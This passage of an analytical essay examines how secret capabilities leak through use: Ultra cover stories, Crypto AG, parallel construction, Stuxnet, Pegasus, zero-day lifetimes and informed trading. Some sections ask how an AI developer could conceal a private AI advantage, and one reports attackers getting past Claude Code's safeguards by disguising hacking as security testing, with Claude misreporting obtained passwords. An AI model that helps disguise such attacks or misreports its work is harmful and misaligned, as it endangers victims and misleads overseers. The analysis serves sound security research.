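Hinsley believed that the Germans never realised Enigma was unsafe, but Meyer thought they came much closer to realising it. In late 1942 the German air force's chief signals officer called Enigma only 50 per cent secure and banned operational orders by radio. From 1943 the Germans behaved as if they knew that the Allies were attacking Enigma with machines. They moved messages to cables and couriers, divided their traffic among more settings and gave each U-boat its own settings. In 1944 a young lieutenant showed that correctly guessing 50 letters of a message was enough to break the settings. The navy ordered new parts for the machine, but it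 ordered them too late to make a difference.

Meyer's account is more convincing on this point because it relies on what the Germans did during the war as well as what they told interrogators afterwards. It also weakens the usual lesson of Ultra. The secret's survival does not prove that the covers were good enough to protect it, because several changes the Germans planned or partly adopted could have ended the codebreaking.

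### A company as a cover

The Italians encrypted their Mediterranean shipping messages with a machine from the firm of Boris Hagelin, a Swedish inventor. After the war he built up Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments. In *The intelligence coup of the century* (2020), Greg Miller of the Washington Post reported that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept control until 2018. Miller drew on internal histories from both agencies, so his account reflects what they chose to record about themselves.

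Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, and many of the machines contained weaknesses that let American and German codebreakers read the messages. In the 1980s, the company's machines accounted for about 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The codebreakers did not have to stage a discovery to explain each message they read, because the company itself was the cover. Customers saw a neutral Swiss supplier with real factories and engineers, and most of the engineers believed in their products. After the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company, only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement.

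The operation survived several exposures that in hindsight look serious enough to have ended it. After losing the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina suspected that its machines were compromised. A company mathematician who knew the secret told the Argentines that the Americans had probably broken an older speech scrambler, and they kept buying. In 1986 President Ronald Reagan publicly described messages between Libya and its embassy in East Berlin. Iran, another customer, became suspicious and in 1992 arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, who knew nothing about the operation. After his release he spoke publicly about his suspicions, and at least half a dozen countries suspended or cancelled contracts, but Iran soon resumed its purchases.

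Replacing a national cipher system is expensive, and governments that had chosen Crypto AG's machines did not want to believe they had made a mistake. The cover gave the CIA decades of access to governments that trusted the company. But the Soviet Union and China, the CIA's two most important opponents, suspected the company's Western connections and never bought from it.

### When the police use a cover

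Police forces also use "parallel construction" to hide where their information comes from. After learning something from a source they want to protect, they find a second way to reach the same evidence and present only the second way in court. *U.S. directs agents to cover up program used to investigate Americans* (2013), by John Shiffman and Kristina Cooke of Reuters, describes how a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration passed on tips from intelligence intercepts, informants and a large database of telephone records. The unit instructed agents to leave it out of reports, testimony and even discussions with prosecutors. A former agent said he might be told only to watch for a certain vehicle at a certain truck stop. State police would then find an excuse to stop it and have a dog search it for drugs.

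Officials defended this as a normal way to protect informants and methods. They argued that the defendant had lost nothing if the traffic stop was lawful and the drugs were real. But US courts generally exclude evidence that results from an illegal search, unless the police also obtained it from an independent source. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court said that a later warrant is not independent if agents sought it because of what they saw during an illegal entry. In parallel construction, the hidden tip prompts the second investigation. If the tip was obtained illegally, the evidence may be inadmissible, but a judge who doesn't know about the tip cannot rule on that.

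Hiding the source of a lead can deprive defendants of evidence that would help them, as well as the chance to have evidence excluded. The source may have been unreliable, or may have pointed to somebody else first. Prosecutors must disclose material evidence that helps the defence, but they can't disclose what the police have kept from them. Most US convictions come from guilty pleas, so in most cases nobody questions the officers under oath. A police force with a private AI system that picked suspects from telephone records could hide the system in the same way, and nobody outside the force would learn how often it was wrong.

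This kind of cover is fragile once a court asks questions. Under a secrecy agreement with the FBI, Baltimore police located phones with a device that imitates a mobile phone mast. In 2014 a judge threatened to hold a detective in contempt for refusing to explain how officers had found a phone, and prosecutors withdrew important evidence instead of answering. The next year another detective testified that the department had used the device about 4,300 times. The cover had lasted through so many uses because few defence lawyers knew there was anything to ask about.

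### Could an AI developer keep up such a cover?

A cover story works best when it is partly true, as the radar story was. An AI developer would have plenty of partly true explanations for its results, including talented staff, more chips and AI tools that anyone can buy. Any of these could account for one good product or one profitable deal. (A later section covers whether the work itself would give the system away.) A long run of successes would be harder to explain, just as the missing convoys were. But outsiders don't know exactly how many chips a developer has or how well it uses them, so the developer could exaggerate its spending for some time before the claim became absurd.

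Keeping insiders quiet would be harder. Bletchley had about 7,000 staff by early 1944, too many to rely on discretion alone. War and criminal penalties helped, as did the division of work. Thousands knew that the Allies were reading important German messages, but very few knew which ones, how, or how quickly. It also helped that the most important leak went to an ally, when a Soviet agent at Bletchley passed decrypts to Moscow.

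An AI developer can divide knowledge of how it trained a model among its employees, but anyone who can use the model freely can discover how capable it is. Employees can also leave for a competitor or, like Mills's sources, talk to a journalist. Crypto AG shows that a commercial organisation can keep a secret from nearly all of its staff. To do the same, a developer would have to keep its best model away from most of the people who could use it.

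Competitors would also be harder to fool than the Germans, who trusted Enigma and looked for any other explanation. AI companies already expect their rivals to have stronger unreleased models, and a surprising result is likely to increase that suspicion. A target outside the industry might be easier to mislead. For example, a software company proud of its security may prefer to blame a breach on a careless employee.

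The British could also use decrypts to check whether their cover stories were working. According to Gilbert, decrypts in March 1943 showed that the Germans had become suspicious. An AI developer can't normally read its competitors' internal messages, so it might not learn that its cover story had failed until they changed their behaviour.

Finally, Britain was lying to an enemy in wartime, but a company that gives investors, customers or regulators a false account of its results may be committing fraud. It can often lawfully say nothing, but then outsiders will come up with their own explanations, and some will be right.

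## How did secret cyber tools become known through their own use?

Hackers usually have to leave code on the computers they break into, so the public knows some government hacking tools in great detail, including Stuxnet, the Equation Group's tools and the Pegasus spyware. Bletchley Park's codebreakers, by contrast, kept their machines in Britain, where the Germans could not examine them.

### Stuxnet

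Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. David Sanger of the New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built it to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Four zero-days in Windows helped it reach the computers that engineers used to program the plant's machinery. It then damaged some of the centrifuges, the spinning cylinders that enrich uranium, by making them speed up in short bursts.

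Axelrod and Iliev describe how Stuxnet kept the changes in centrifuge speed off the plant's control panel. The worm also concealed its changes to the controllers' code, so engineers who checked the code would have found nothing wrong. The plant's staff would have known only that too many centrifuges were failing.

Outsiders noticed Stuxnet because of the way it spread. On 17 June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a security company in Belarus, reported the program, which used an unpatched Windows flaw to travel on USB sticks. The American security company Symantec began its own investigation in July, and later recalled that much of the press coverage focused on this flaw and missed the rest of the program (Symantec, 2010). Microsoft patched the flaw on 2 August. By 6 August Symantec's analysts had worked out that Stuxnet could alter industrial controllers and hide the alterations. In September Microsoft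 patched another of the four previously unpatched Windows flaws that Stuxnet used.

Each copy of Stuxnet also stored details of the computers it had passed through and when. In a 2011 dossier, Symantec used 3,280 samples to trace 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections in five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. By the end of September 2010 the worm had reached about 100,000 computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran.

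Axelrod and Iliev put the time before detection at 17 months, but an earlier version of the worm escaped notice for longer. Somebody submitted it to a malware-scanning service in November 2007, and nobody recognised it until Symantec identified it in 2013.

The earlier version attacked the plant's valves instead of changing the centrifuges' speed, and it had fewer ways to spread. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, argued in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that the attackers later switched to a method that was easier to detect, and must have accepted the risk. Symantec's data partly support this account. A version from March 2010, which had more ways of copying itself than the one from June 2009, caused 69 per cent of the infections that Symantec traced. But Symantec had recovered few samples from 2009. Chance also played a part, because a version from April 2010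 that was almost identical to the March one spread much less.

The attackers may have had reason to hurry. A criminal program was already exploiting the USB flaw in November 2008, and a security magazine published details of another of the four flaws in April 2009. Microsoft fixed neither flaw until after Stuxnet was discovered, but the attackers could not have counted on that delay.

Sanger reported that President Obama decided to continue the attacks after the worm escaped, and that a wave some weeks after its public discovery disabled nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then running. The Institute for Science and International Security, which analyses nuclear programmes, however, linked Stuxnet to about 1,000 centrifuges that Iran had replaced around the start of 2010, months before the discovery. If Sanger's dates are right, the attackers got some of their best results while security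 companies were already analysing the worm.

Experts also disagree about how much the damage mattered. Langner told the Jerusalem Post in December 2010 that Stuxnet had set Iran's programme back by two years. Axelrod and Iliev estimated about six months, since Iran seems to have repaired the damage within two months of the attack. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), doubted that the attack had caused any serious delay. She noted that inspectors' figures showed Iran's enrichment growing over the period, and suggested that the attack had made Iran more careful. Those figures are hard to reconcile with a two-year delay but compatible with a delay of some months, because enrichment might have grown faster without the worm.

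The discovery had other harmful effects. It weakened the norm against sabotaging industry by computer, and Iran later attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco with malware that spread to 30,000 workstations. Aramco's staff noticed at once and finished cleaning up within four days. Axelrod and Iliev also credited the discovery with making operators of power stations and pipelines in the United States start to take such attacks seriously.

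### The Equation Group

In February 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky described hackers it named the Equation Group. Outside experts widely believe that the group belonged to the NSA. According to a headline cited in *A matter of time*, an article by the political scientist Max Smeets, the group had stayed hidden for 14 years. Kaspersky could not establish the number of victims because the group's software could delete itself.

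Some of the evidence came from reused methods, which give investigators a way to connect separate operations. Kaspersky found that a worm the group had used in 2008 exploited two of the flaws that Stuxnet later used. Once analysts had studied Stuxnet, they could recognise the use of those flaws in older samples.

The Equation Group suffered a much larger loss soon afterwards, but its use of the tools probably had little to do with it. In August 2016 an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish the Equation Group's tools, and released the largest batch in April 2017. Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got them. One of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years.

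Microsoft had released a fix a month before the April leak, but many organisations had not installed it. In May 2017 somebody used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. The leaked tools also helped to spread NotPetya, another destructive program. Each attack did billions of dollars of damage, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019). The NSA had used EternalBlue for years without losing control of it, but within weeks of the leak other people were using it worldwide.

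There is better evidence that use revealed a related tool. Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that the Buckeye hacking group, which investigators link to China, used a version of an Equation Group backdoor on 31 March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published it. A backdoor is a program that lets an intruder return to a computer. The first known target was in Hong Kong, and an hour later the group attacked a school or university in Belgium.

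Symantec suggested that Buckeye might have captured network traffic from an Equation Group attack and used it to build its own version of the tool. Buckeye's version differed from the leaked one and could attack newer releases of Windows. Buckeye also never used the Equation Group's software for managing its tools, so it had probably seen only part of the collection. These details fit reconstruction better than theft of the whole archive.

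Buckeye could still have found a few tools on a badly protected server or obtained them from an insider. Symantec's report describes these explanations as less supported but does not rule them out. The company was firmer in its press release, which is reproduced in Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*. There, the company said this was the first case it had seen of a group recovering unknown tools that had been used against it and then attacking others with them. CERT-EU (2019), the computer security team of the European Union's institutions, was more cautious and said nobody knew how Buckeye obtained the tool. Reconstruction is the most likely explanation, but the evidence for it is one company's reading of the code.

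Buckeye combined the copied backdoor with its own zero-day, which worked for nearly three years after the first known attack. Symantec reported the flaw to Microsoft in September 2018, and Microsoft patched it in March 2019. By the time of the patch, US prosecutors had charged three alleged members of Buckeye, and the group had apparently been inactive since mid-2017. But someone kept using the group's tools and prepared a new version 11 days after the patch.

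### Pegasus

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells governments Pegasus, software that takes over a phone and gives the customer access to its contents. The US and Israel could choose when to use Stuxnet, but NSO's income depends on many customers using its product often. If one customer carelessly exposes a way into phones, all the others can lose it too.

In August 2016, the campaigner Ahmed Mansoor received suspicious text messages in the United Arab Emirates. He sent them to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, which traced them to an early version of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware and described the three zero-days it used in *The Million Dollar Dissident* (2016). Apple released a fix 15 days after Citizen Lab discovered the attack. NSO found other ways to break into iPhones, but several of those were also discovered and fixed over the following years.

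| Way into the phone | Known use | How its owner lost it |
|---|---|---|
| Three iPhone zero-days | 2016 | Mansoor passed on the messages; Apple patched the flaws |
| "Heaven", through WhatsApp | From about April 2018 | WhatsApp changed its software in September and December 2018 |
| "Eden", through WhatsApp | From February 2019 | WhatsApp noticed attacks on about 1,400 devices in May 2019 and blocked it |
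| "Erised", through WhatsApp | After Eden | WhatsApp blocked it some time after May 2020 |
| Three iPhone methods | 2022 | Researchers examined activists' phones; Apple strengthened its software |
| "BLASTPASS", against iPhones | 2023 | Researchers checked the phone of a civil society worker; Apple patched the flaws |

Much of the history of NSO's WhatsApp methods became public because WhatsApp sued. According to The Record's *1,400 Pegasus spyware infections detailed in WhatsApp's lawsuit filings*, WhatsApp told the court that NSO had kept offering Erised to customers after the lawsuit began. An NSO employee had told colleagues over WhatsApp that a change to its servers was making every installation fail.

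Researchers gained most from customers using the same product on many phones. In Citizen Lab's *Triple Threat* (2023), analysts examining phones in Mexico recognised four traces from infections in 2021. They used these to find further traces, searched other phones for those, and eventually identified three methods that NSO's customers had used in 2022. They found the January method only when they re-examined older evidence. It had left very few traces, all on one phone.

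Apple also helped expose these tools by warning people it believed attackers had targeted. Targets described in *Triple Threat* received such warnings in November and December 2022 and in March 2023. For a short time, phones in Apple's high-security Lockdown Mode also showed a notice when someone tried one of the methods on them. The notices later stopped, though NSO still seemed to be using the method, so Citizen Lab suspected that NSO had found a way to avoid triggering them.

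NSO also changed Pegasus to erase more of its traces from a phone's logs. In response, Citizen Lab did not publish the traces it was still using to recognise Pegasus, because NSO would have removed them. A group that detects spyware therefore faces much the same problem as the company that makes it, because the company can learn from every finding the group publishes.

In WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO, Judge Phyllis Hamilton found the company liable in December 2024 for the 2019 attacks. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages. That October the judge cut the punitive damages to about $4 million and ordered NSO to stay off WhatsApp permanently. NSO had warned that such an order could force it out of business, according to an article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Record's *Judge rules that NSO cannot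 continue to install spyware via WhatsApp* reports that she refused to suspend the order during NSO's appeal. The appeal was still pending in May 2026, when eleven organisations filed Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in support of WhatsApp.

In June 2026 WhatsApp returned to the judge and accused NSO of breaking the order. An investigator at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, said he had found 23 new accounts with features that the company associated with NSO, but he did not explain exactly how he had made the connection. Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*, reports that the judge refused on 16 October to hold NSO in contempt. She ruled that WhatsApp had failed to prove a violation, without finding that NSO had obeyed the order. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, quotes her as saying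 that WhatsApp "took a calculated risk" by limiting the detail in its evidence. Apple had dropped its own case against NSO in 2024 because continuing might have exposed security information.

According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*, a court dismissed a suit against NSO Group by journalists from the Salvadoran news organisation El Faro on 30 September 2026, and the journalists plan to appeal. In Poland, prosecutors have charged nine people in an investigation of surveillance with Pegasus. Starks (2026), in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*, reports Tusk's claim that NSO could see data its customers collected. NSO has long denied this. If Tusk is right, governments that spied with Pegasus were also giving a foreign company access to what they collected.

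Pegasus is still in use after ten years of such discoveries. *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026) reported that Citizen Lab confirmed its first Pegasus infection of the year in September 2026, in Serbia. The next month, Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reported that somebody had used Pegasus to hack the rector of the University of Belgrade, a prominent supporter of the student protests.

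NSO has survived because it sells the ability to get into phones, which does not depend on any one flaw. When it loses a way in, its engineers look for another. Smeets argued that the short life of cyberweapons favours great powers, and NSO's survival suggests that a company with enough money and talent can also keep up. Each exposure still leads to spending on engineers, interrupted service and lawsuits.

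An AI system that finds software flaws would give its owner a similar advantage. If defenders discovered an attack and patched the flaw behind it, the owner would lose that flaw but keep the system, which could search for the next one. The code left on the victim's computer might not reveal that AI had found the flaw. Exploiting many useful flaws in quick succession would look suspicious, but a well-funded team of human researchers could produce the same pattern.

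Exposed methods can also remain useful to other people. In 2024 Google reported that Russian government hackers were using exploits identical or very similar to ones from NSO and another spyware company, Intellexa. Apple and Google had already patched the flaws, so the attacks worked only on devices without the updates. Axelrod and Iliev similarly wrote that targets often discovered Chinese military espionage, but it continued because many of them had neglected known weaknesses.

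### A campaign that the model provider discovered

In these cases, investigators usually began with a victim's computer or phone. Anthropic, however, discovered a campaign from the attackers' side. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, attributes it to a group that Anthropic believed, with high confidence, was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into a few of them.

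According to Anthropic, AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. The operators hid their purpose by presenting the work as legitimate security testing and splitting it into tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations.

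The group mostly used hacking tools that anybody can obtain, so the code on a victim's computer might have revealed little about who was responsible or how much AI had done. Each target could at most have seen its own share of the campaign. Anthropic's records showed the whole range of targets, the operators' instructions, Claude's responses and the pace of the requests. They also showed Claude's mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

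Security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing too few technical details for others to check its account or look for the same attackers. Anthropic had a commercial interest in presenting its model as powerful and its monitoring as effective, but it also had some reason to play the incident down, because attackers had misused its product.

The attackers had no private AI advantage, since anyone could buy access to the same product. Using it gave them speed and labour, but it also let an American company record what they were doing.

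### How long do unused flaws stay secret?

People discovered Stuxnet and the Pegasus methods by examining tools in use. A flaw that its owner never uses leaves no traces of use to examine, but somebody else may discover it independently, or a programmer may remove it by accident. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, this risk determines the flaw's persistence.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied how long software flaws stay secret. They used a private supplier's records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. On average, a flaw became public 6.9 years after the supplier first found it. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, while another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent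 of the flaws in the stockpile.

Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris found a higher rate in *Taking Stock* (2017). They examined more than 4,000 flaws in browsers, phone software and other widely used programs, and estimated that 15 to 20 per cent of flaws are rediscovered within a year. At that rate, a stockpiled flaw has a 56 to 67 per cent chance of rediscovery within five years, compared with about 25 per cent at a rate of 5.7 per cent a year.

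Each estimate has a bias. Herr and his colleagues counted flaws that researchers had already reported, which are likely to be easier to find. RAND's supplier employed skilled people to look for flaws that would last, and its collection may not resemble anyone else's. A government's best flaws probably survive longer than the average flaw in a public database.

Flaws in active use are discovered sooner than unused ones. Axelrod and Iliev cited an average of 312 days before a zero-day attack is discovered. If the risk of discovery were constant over time, such an attack would have about a 31 per cent chance of going undiscovered for a year. For an unused flaw with RAND's average life of 6.9 years, the chance would be about 87 per cent. The comparison is rough, but it supports the idea that using a flaw greatly shortens the time it stays secret.

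AI systems that search for flaws probably reduce the second figure. In July 2025 Google said that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about. Google's analysts had seen signs that somebody was preparing to exploit it, which guided the agent's search, and the developers fixed it in time. The following month, in the final of a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 real ones. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was a further advance, and the company restricted its release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability.

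Defenders can find many flaws and still miss most of those in an attacker's stockpile. If a program contains 1,000 flaws and defenders find 100 of them at random in a year, a particular secret flaw has a 90 per cent chance of remaining undiscovered. That chance falls if both sides use similar models, which are likely to find the same flaws. The owner's prospects improve if programmers, or AI systems that write code, add flaws faster than defenders remove them. Much old equipment never receives updates, so a flaw in it can remain usable long after it becomes widely known.

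RAND's data end in 2016, so its average of 6.9 years is probably too long for popular software that AI systems now examine constantly. If the average life of an unused flaw fell to one year, its chance of surviving the next year would be about 37 per cent, only slightly better than the 31 per cent for a flaw in use. Its owner would then have little reason to save it for a better occasion, so AI discovery could make stockpiles less valuable and also encourage owners to use them sooner.

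### The tools that nobody found

All these histories come from tools that somebody eventually discovered. If governments built 100 tools, and defenders found half of them after an average of a year and never found the rest, the public record would contain only the 50 that were found. A reader might then conclude that nobody can keep such a tool secret for long. The 312-day figure has the same weakness, because researchers can measure the length of an attack only once they know about it.

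Several of the cases in this section were nearly missed. The early version of Stuxnet sat in a collection of malware samples for more than five years before analysts recognised it. Citizen Lab found one of the three 2022 methods only because it rechecked its old evidence. Even after Kaspersky discovered the Equation Group, the number of its victims remained unclear. Each discovery depended partly on luck, so it is reasonable to assume that other tools were never discovered.

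The record also depends on who agrees to have their phone examined. Citizen Lab examines the phones of activists, journalists and others who ask for help or volunteer for a study. NSO says it sells Pegasus for use against criminals and terrorists, but few of them submit their phones for examination. The known cases therefore reveal a good deal about the abuse of Pegasus but little about how often customers use it undetected.

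RAND avoided part of this problem by starting from a supplier's secret collection of flaws, many of which were still unknown to the public. But the records cover how long the flaws lasted, not how often customers used them or whether anybody noticed. Model providers have a different limitation, since they can detect only attackers who use their models. Their reports will therefore tend to describe groups that rent AI and miss those that run a strong model of their own.

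## How do prices give away a trader who knows more than others?

A trader who knows more than others usually trades through a broker who doesn't tell the market her name. But if she knows that a share is too cheap, she can profit only by buying it, and her buying pushes the price towards what she knows the share is worth. Price impact, which is how far a trade moves the market price, therefore costs her money and exposes some of what she knows.

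How much an informed trader reveals depends on who else is trading. Market makers are firms that quote prices and trade with whoever comes. They lose money to customers who know more than they do, so they raise the price when customers are mostly buying and lower it when customers are mostly selling. Noise traders are customers who trade for reasons unrelated to what the share is worth, such as needing cash for a house or following a hunch. A market maker that receives an order for 1,000 shares can't tell whether it came from an informed trader or a noise trader.

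### One round of trading

In *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, Kyle (1985) worked out how much an informed trader should buy when market makers are watching for her. He called her an insider, but she could equally be an outsider with a better forecast.

The insider knows that the share will turn out to be worth v. Everybody else knows only that v is normally distributed with mean p₀ and variance Σ₀. The insider orders x shares, and noise traders together order u shares, where u is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σu. (A negative order is a sale.) The market makers see only the total, y = x + u, and competition forces them to set the price equal to their best estimate of v.

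Suppose they raise the price by λ for each share ordered, so that p = p₀ + λy. The noise averages out to zero, so an insider who orders x shares expects a profit of

x(v − p₀ − λx).

This is greatest when x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). If β stands for 1/(2λ), her order is x = β(v − p₀). The market makers know that she trades this way, and their best estimate of v rises with each share ordered by

λ = βΣ₀ / (β²Σ₀ + σu²).

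Both conditions hold only if β²Σ₀ = σu², which means that her orders vary exactly as much as the noise traders' do. It follows that

β = σu/√Σ₀ and λ = √Σ₀/(2σu).

Kyle proved that no other pair of linear rules forms an equilibrium. *The one-period Kyle model has one equilibrium* (2026) proved that no non-linear pair does either.

If the uncertainty about the share's value, √Σ₀, is $10 and the noise, σu, is 1,000 shares, then β is 100 shares per dollar and λ is half a cent per share. An insider who knows that the share is worth $10 more than its price buys 1,000 shares. She expects to push the price up by $5, which leaves her a profit of $5 a share, or $5,000 in total, more than any other order would earn her.

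| Shares she buys | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected price move | $2.50 | $5.00 | $7.50 | $10.00 |
| Expected profit | $3,750 | $5,000 | $3,750 | $0 |

After this one round, half of the initial variance is gone, so the market makers' uncertainty has fallen from $10 to about $7. If the noise doubles, she buys twice as many shares and makes twice the profit, but the price moves just as far and reveals just as much.

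Kyle's market makers know that an informed trader is present and how much she usually knows. The owner of a private AI advantage may be able to hide this from them. Suppose they think her information is typically worth $2 a share when it is worth $10. They then raise the price by only a tenth of a cent for each share ordered. With the same $10 edge, she buys 5,000 shares, moves the price by the same $5 and makes $25,000. But on the market makers' assumptions, net orders that large should occur only about once in 2,500 rounds. If she traded like this often, they would soon realise that someone's information was worth more than they had assumed.

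### Many rounds and several rivals

When trading goes on all day, the insider spreads her orders out. Kyle found that in the limit of continuous trading, her information enters the price at a constant rate, so half of the variance remains at midday and none at the close. Her expected profit in the example is $10,000, twice what she makes in a single round with the same total amount of noise. Her information is worthless after the close, so she has no reason to keep any of it secret past then, unlike the informed player in Aumann and Maschler's endless games.

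Over any few minutes, an informed trader's orders are tiny compared with those of noise traders, so a market maker who looks at them one by one would find nothing odd. But noise traders' orders tend to cancel out, while hers tend to push the price the same way, so over the day she determines where it ends up.

An insider can profit from trading patiently only if no one else has the same information. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) models several traders who share the same private information. Their trading reveals most of it very rapidly, and all of it at once when trading becomes continuous, because each wants to trade before the others have moved the price. Competition has a similar effect even in Kyle's one-round model, where the same algebra gives the results below for n traders who share a $10 edge.

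| Informed traders | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares they buy in total | 1,000 | 1,414 | 2,236 | 3,162 |
| Expected price move | $5.00 | $6.67 | $8.33 | $9.09 |
| Expected profit for each | $5,000 | $2,357 | $745 | $287 |
| Variance left afterwards | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/11 |

A single rival costs the first trader more than half of her profit.

Informed traders reveal their information more slowly if they know different things. Back, Cao and Willard (2000) found in *Imperfect Competition among Informed Traders* that prices late in the trading period then contain less information than they would with a single insider. By that point trading has revealed the information the traders share, and each holds back what only she knows. Hedge funds that feed the same news to the same rented model are closer to traders with the same information, because their forecasts will be nearly identical,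 while a fund with its own model is closer to a trader who knows something the others don't.

### Why some information stays out of prices

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that if prices revealed all information, nobody would pay to gather it, and prices would then have none to reveal. In their model, traders can buy information for a fixed cost or try to infer it from the price. Random changes in the asset's supply make the inference less accurate. Traders keep buying information until those who paid for it are no better off, after the cost, than those who didn't.

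In the table above, if the information costs $2,000 a round, two traders will buy it, since each earns $2,357. If a third trader bought it, each would earn only $1,443, so she stays out, and one-third of the variance is never reflected in the price.

Suppose one of the two traders has an AI system that finds the same information for $200. She places the same orders as her rival, so nothing in the market reveals her advantage, but she keeps $2,157 a round and her rival keeps $357. An AI advantage that only makes research cheaper is much easier to hide in a market than one that produces better forecasts.

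### When the trades themselves become public

Company directors in many countries have to disclose trades in their own company's shares soon after making them. In Kyle's model, this would end the advantage of an insider who trades by a fixed rule, because anyone who knew the rule could work out the share's true value, v, from her first order. *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades* (Huddart, Hughes and Levine, 2001) showed that she responds by adding random noise to her orders.

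With two rounds of trading and the same numbers as before (1,000 shares of noise in each round), an insider with a $10 edge aims to buy about 707 shares in the first round, then adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 707. About one time in six, she sells shares that she knows are too cheap. In the second round, she no longer needs to hide her information for later trades, so she trades on everything she still knows.

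Disclosure cuts her average profit over the two rounds from about $8,780 to about $7,070, and the variance left after the first round from 69 per cent to 50 per cent. The rule helps the market, though less than it would if she traded honestly. Her random orders resemble the wrong rows that Aumann and Maschler's informed player sometimes chooses.

Traders who don't have to report every order can still reveal their trades in other ways. *Kyle Meets Friedman* mentions that US funds file their holdings with the regulator, which gives an imperfect record of what they bought, and that high-frequency traders can partly detect how much an informed investor is trading.

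### Do real prices give informed traders away?

An investor who buys more than 5 per cent of a US company and means to influence it has to say so publicly and list its trades over the previous 60 days. The share price usually rises at the news, so the investor knew something valuable while it was buying. In *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?* (2015), Pierre Collin-Dufresne and Vyacheslav Fos used these filings to test whether the usual signs of informed trading appear on the days when these investors trade.

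On days when activists bought shares, prices rose, but standard measures of informed trading, including estimates of price impact, were lower than normal. Activists chose days when the market was busy and easy to trade in. They also used limit orders, which name a price and wait for a seller to accept it. Kyle's insider can do neither, because the level of noise trading in the model never changes and she has to take whatever price the market makers set. Real informed traders can therefore do more to hide their trades than the model allows.

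Prosecuted insider traders are another sample of people who certainly knew something. Lisa Meulbroek's 1992 study of US cases from the 1980s found that prices moved abnormally by about 3 per cent on the days when insiders traded. Almost half of the rise in target companies' share prices before takeover announcements happened on those days. In *Chasing Private Information* (2019), Marcin Kacperczyk and Emiliano Pagnotta examined more than 5,000 illegal trades and found that volume and volatility were unusually high when insiders traded. Bid-ask spreads, the gaps between market makers' buying and selling prices, were narrower, although market makers who fear informed traders should widen them.

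Prosecuted insiders may be clumsier than the ones who aren't caught. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta partly addressed this by checking cases that may have begun with a whistleblower instead of a suspicious trade. Vinay Patel and Tālis Putniņš estimated how much prosecutors miss. They concluded that insider trading occurs in about one in five takeovers and one in 20 quarterly earnings announcements, far more than are prosecuted. In a later study of 530 investigations, Kacperczyk and Pagnotta found that insiders who faced heavier penalties traded less aggressively and saved their trades for more valuable tips. Axelrod and Iliev's threshold predicts this behaviour when exposure becomes more harmful to the trader.

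Prices reflect what insiders know, but they don't reliably show who the insiders are, or even whether any are trading. Investigators usually identify people by starting from an announcement and working back through brokers' records.

Publishing a method exposes far more than trading on it does. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff followed 97 characteristics that academics had found to predict share returns. Compared with the period originally studied, returns from trading on these characteristics were 26 per cent lower between the end of that period and publication, and 58 per cent lower after publication. Some of the early fall probably reflects patterns that had only appeared by chance, and the further 32 points are the best estimate of the effect of publication itself. A good part of the return survived. Knowing about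 a pattern isn't enough to remove it if the shares are expensive to trade.

### Jane Street's Indian options

Jane Street, an American trading firm, lost control of a secret trading strategy in 2024, though nobody had deduced it from prices. According to Jane Street's *Amended Complaint* (2024), the firm began researching the strategy in 2018, refined it partly with machine learning, and expanded the team from five people to about 25. In February 2024, two of its traders left for Millennium, a hedge fund. The complaint alleged that one of them had earlier suggested keeping the strategy's profits out of the firm's internal accounts because they were large enough to attract attention.

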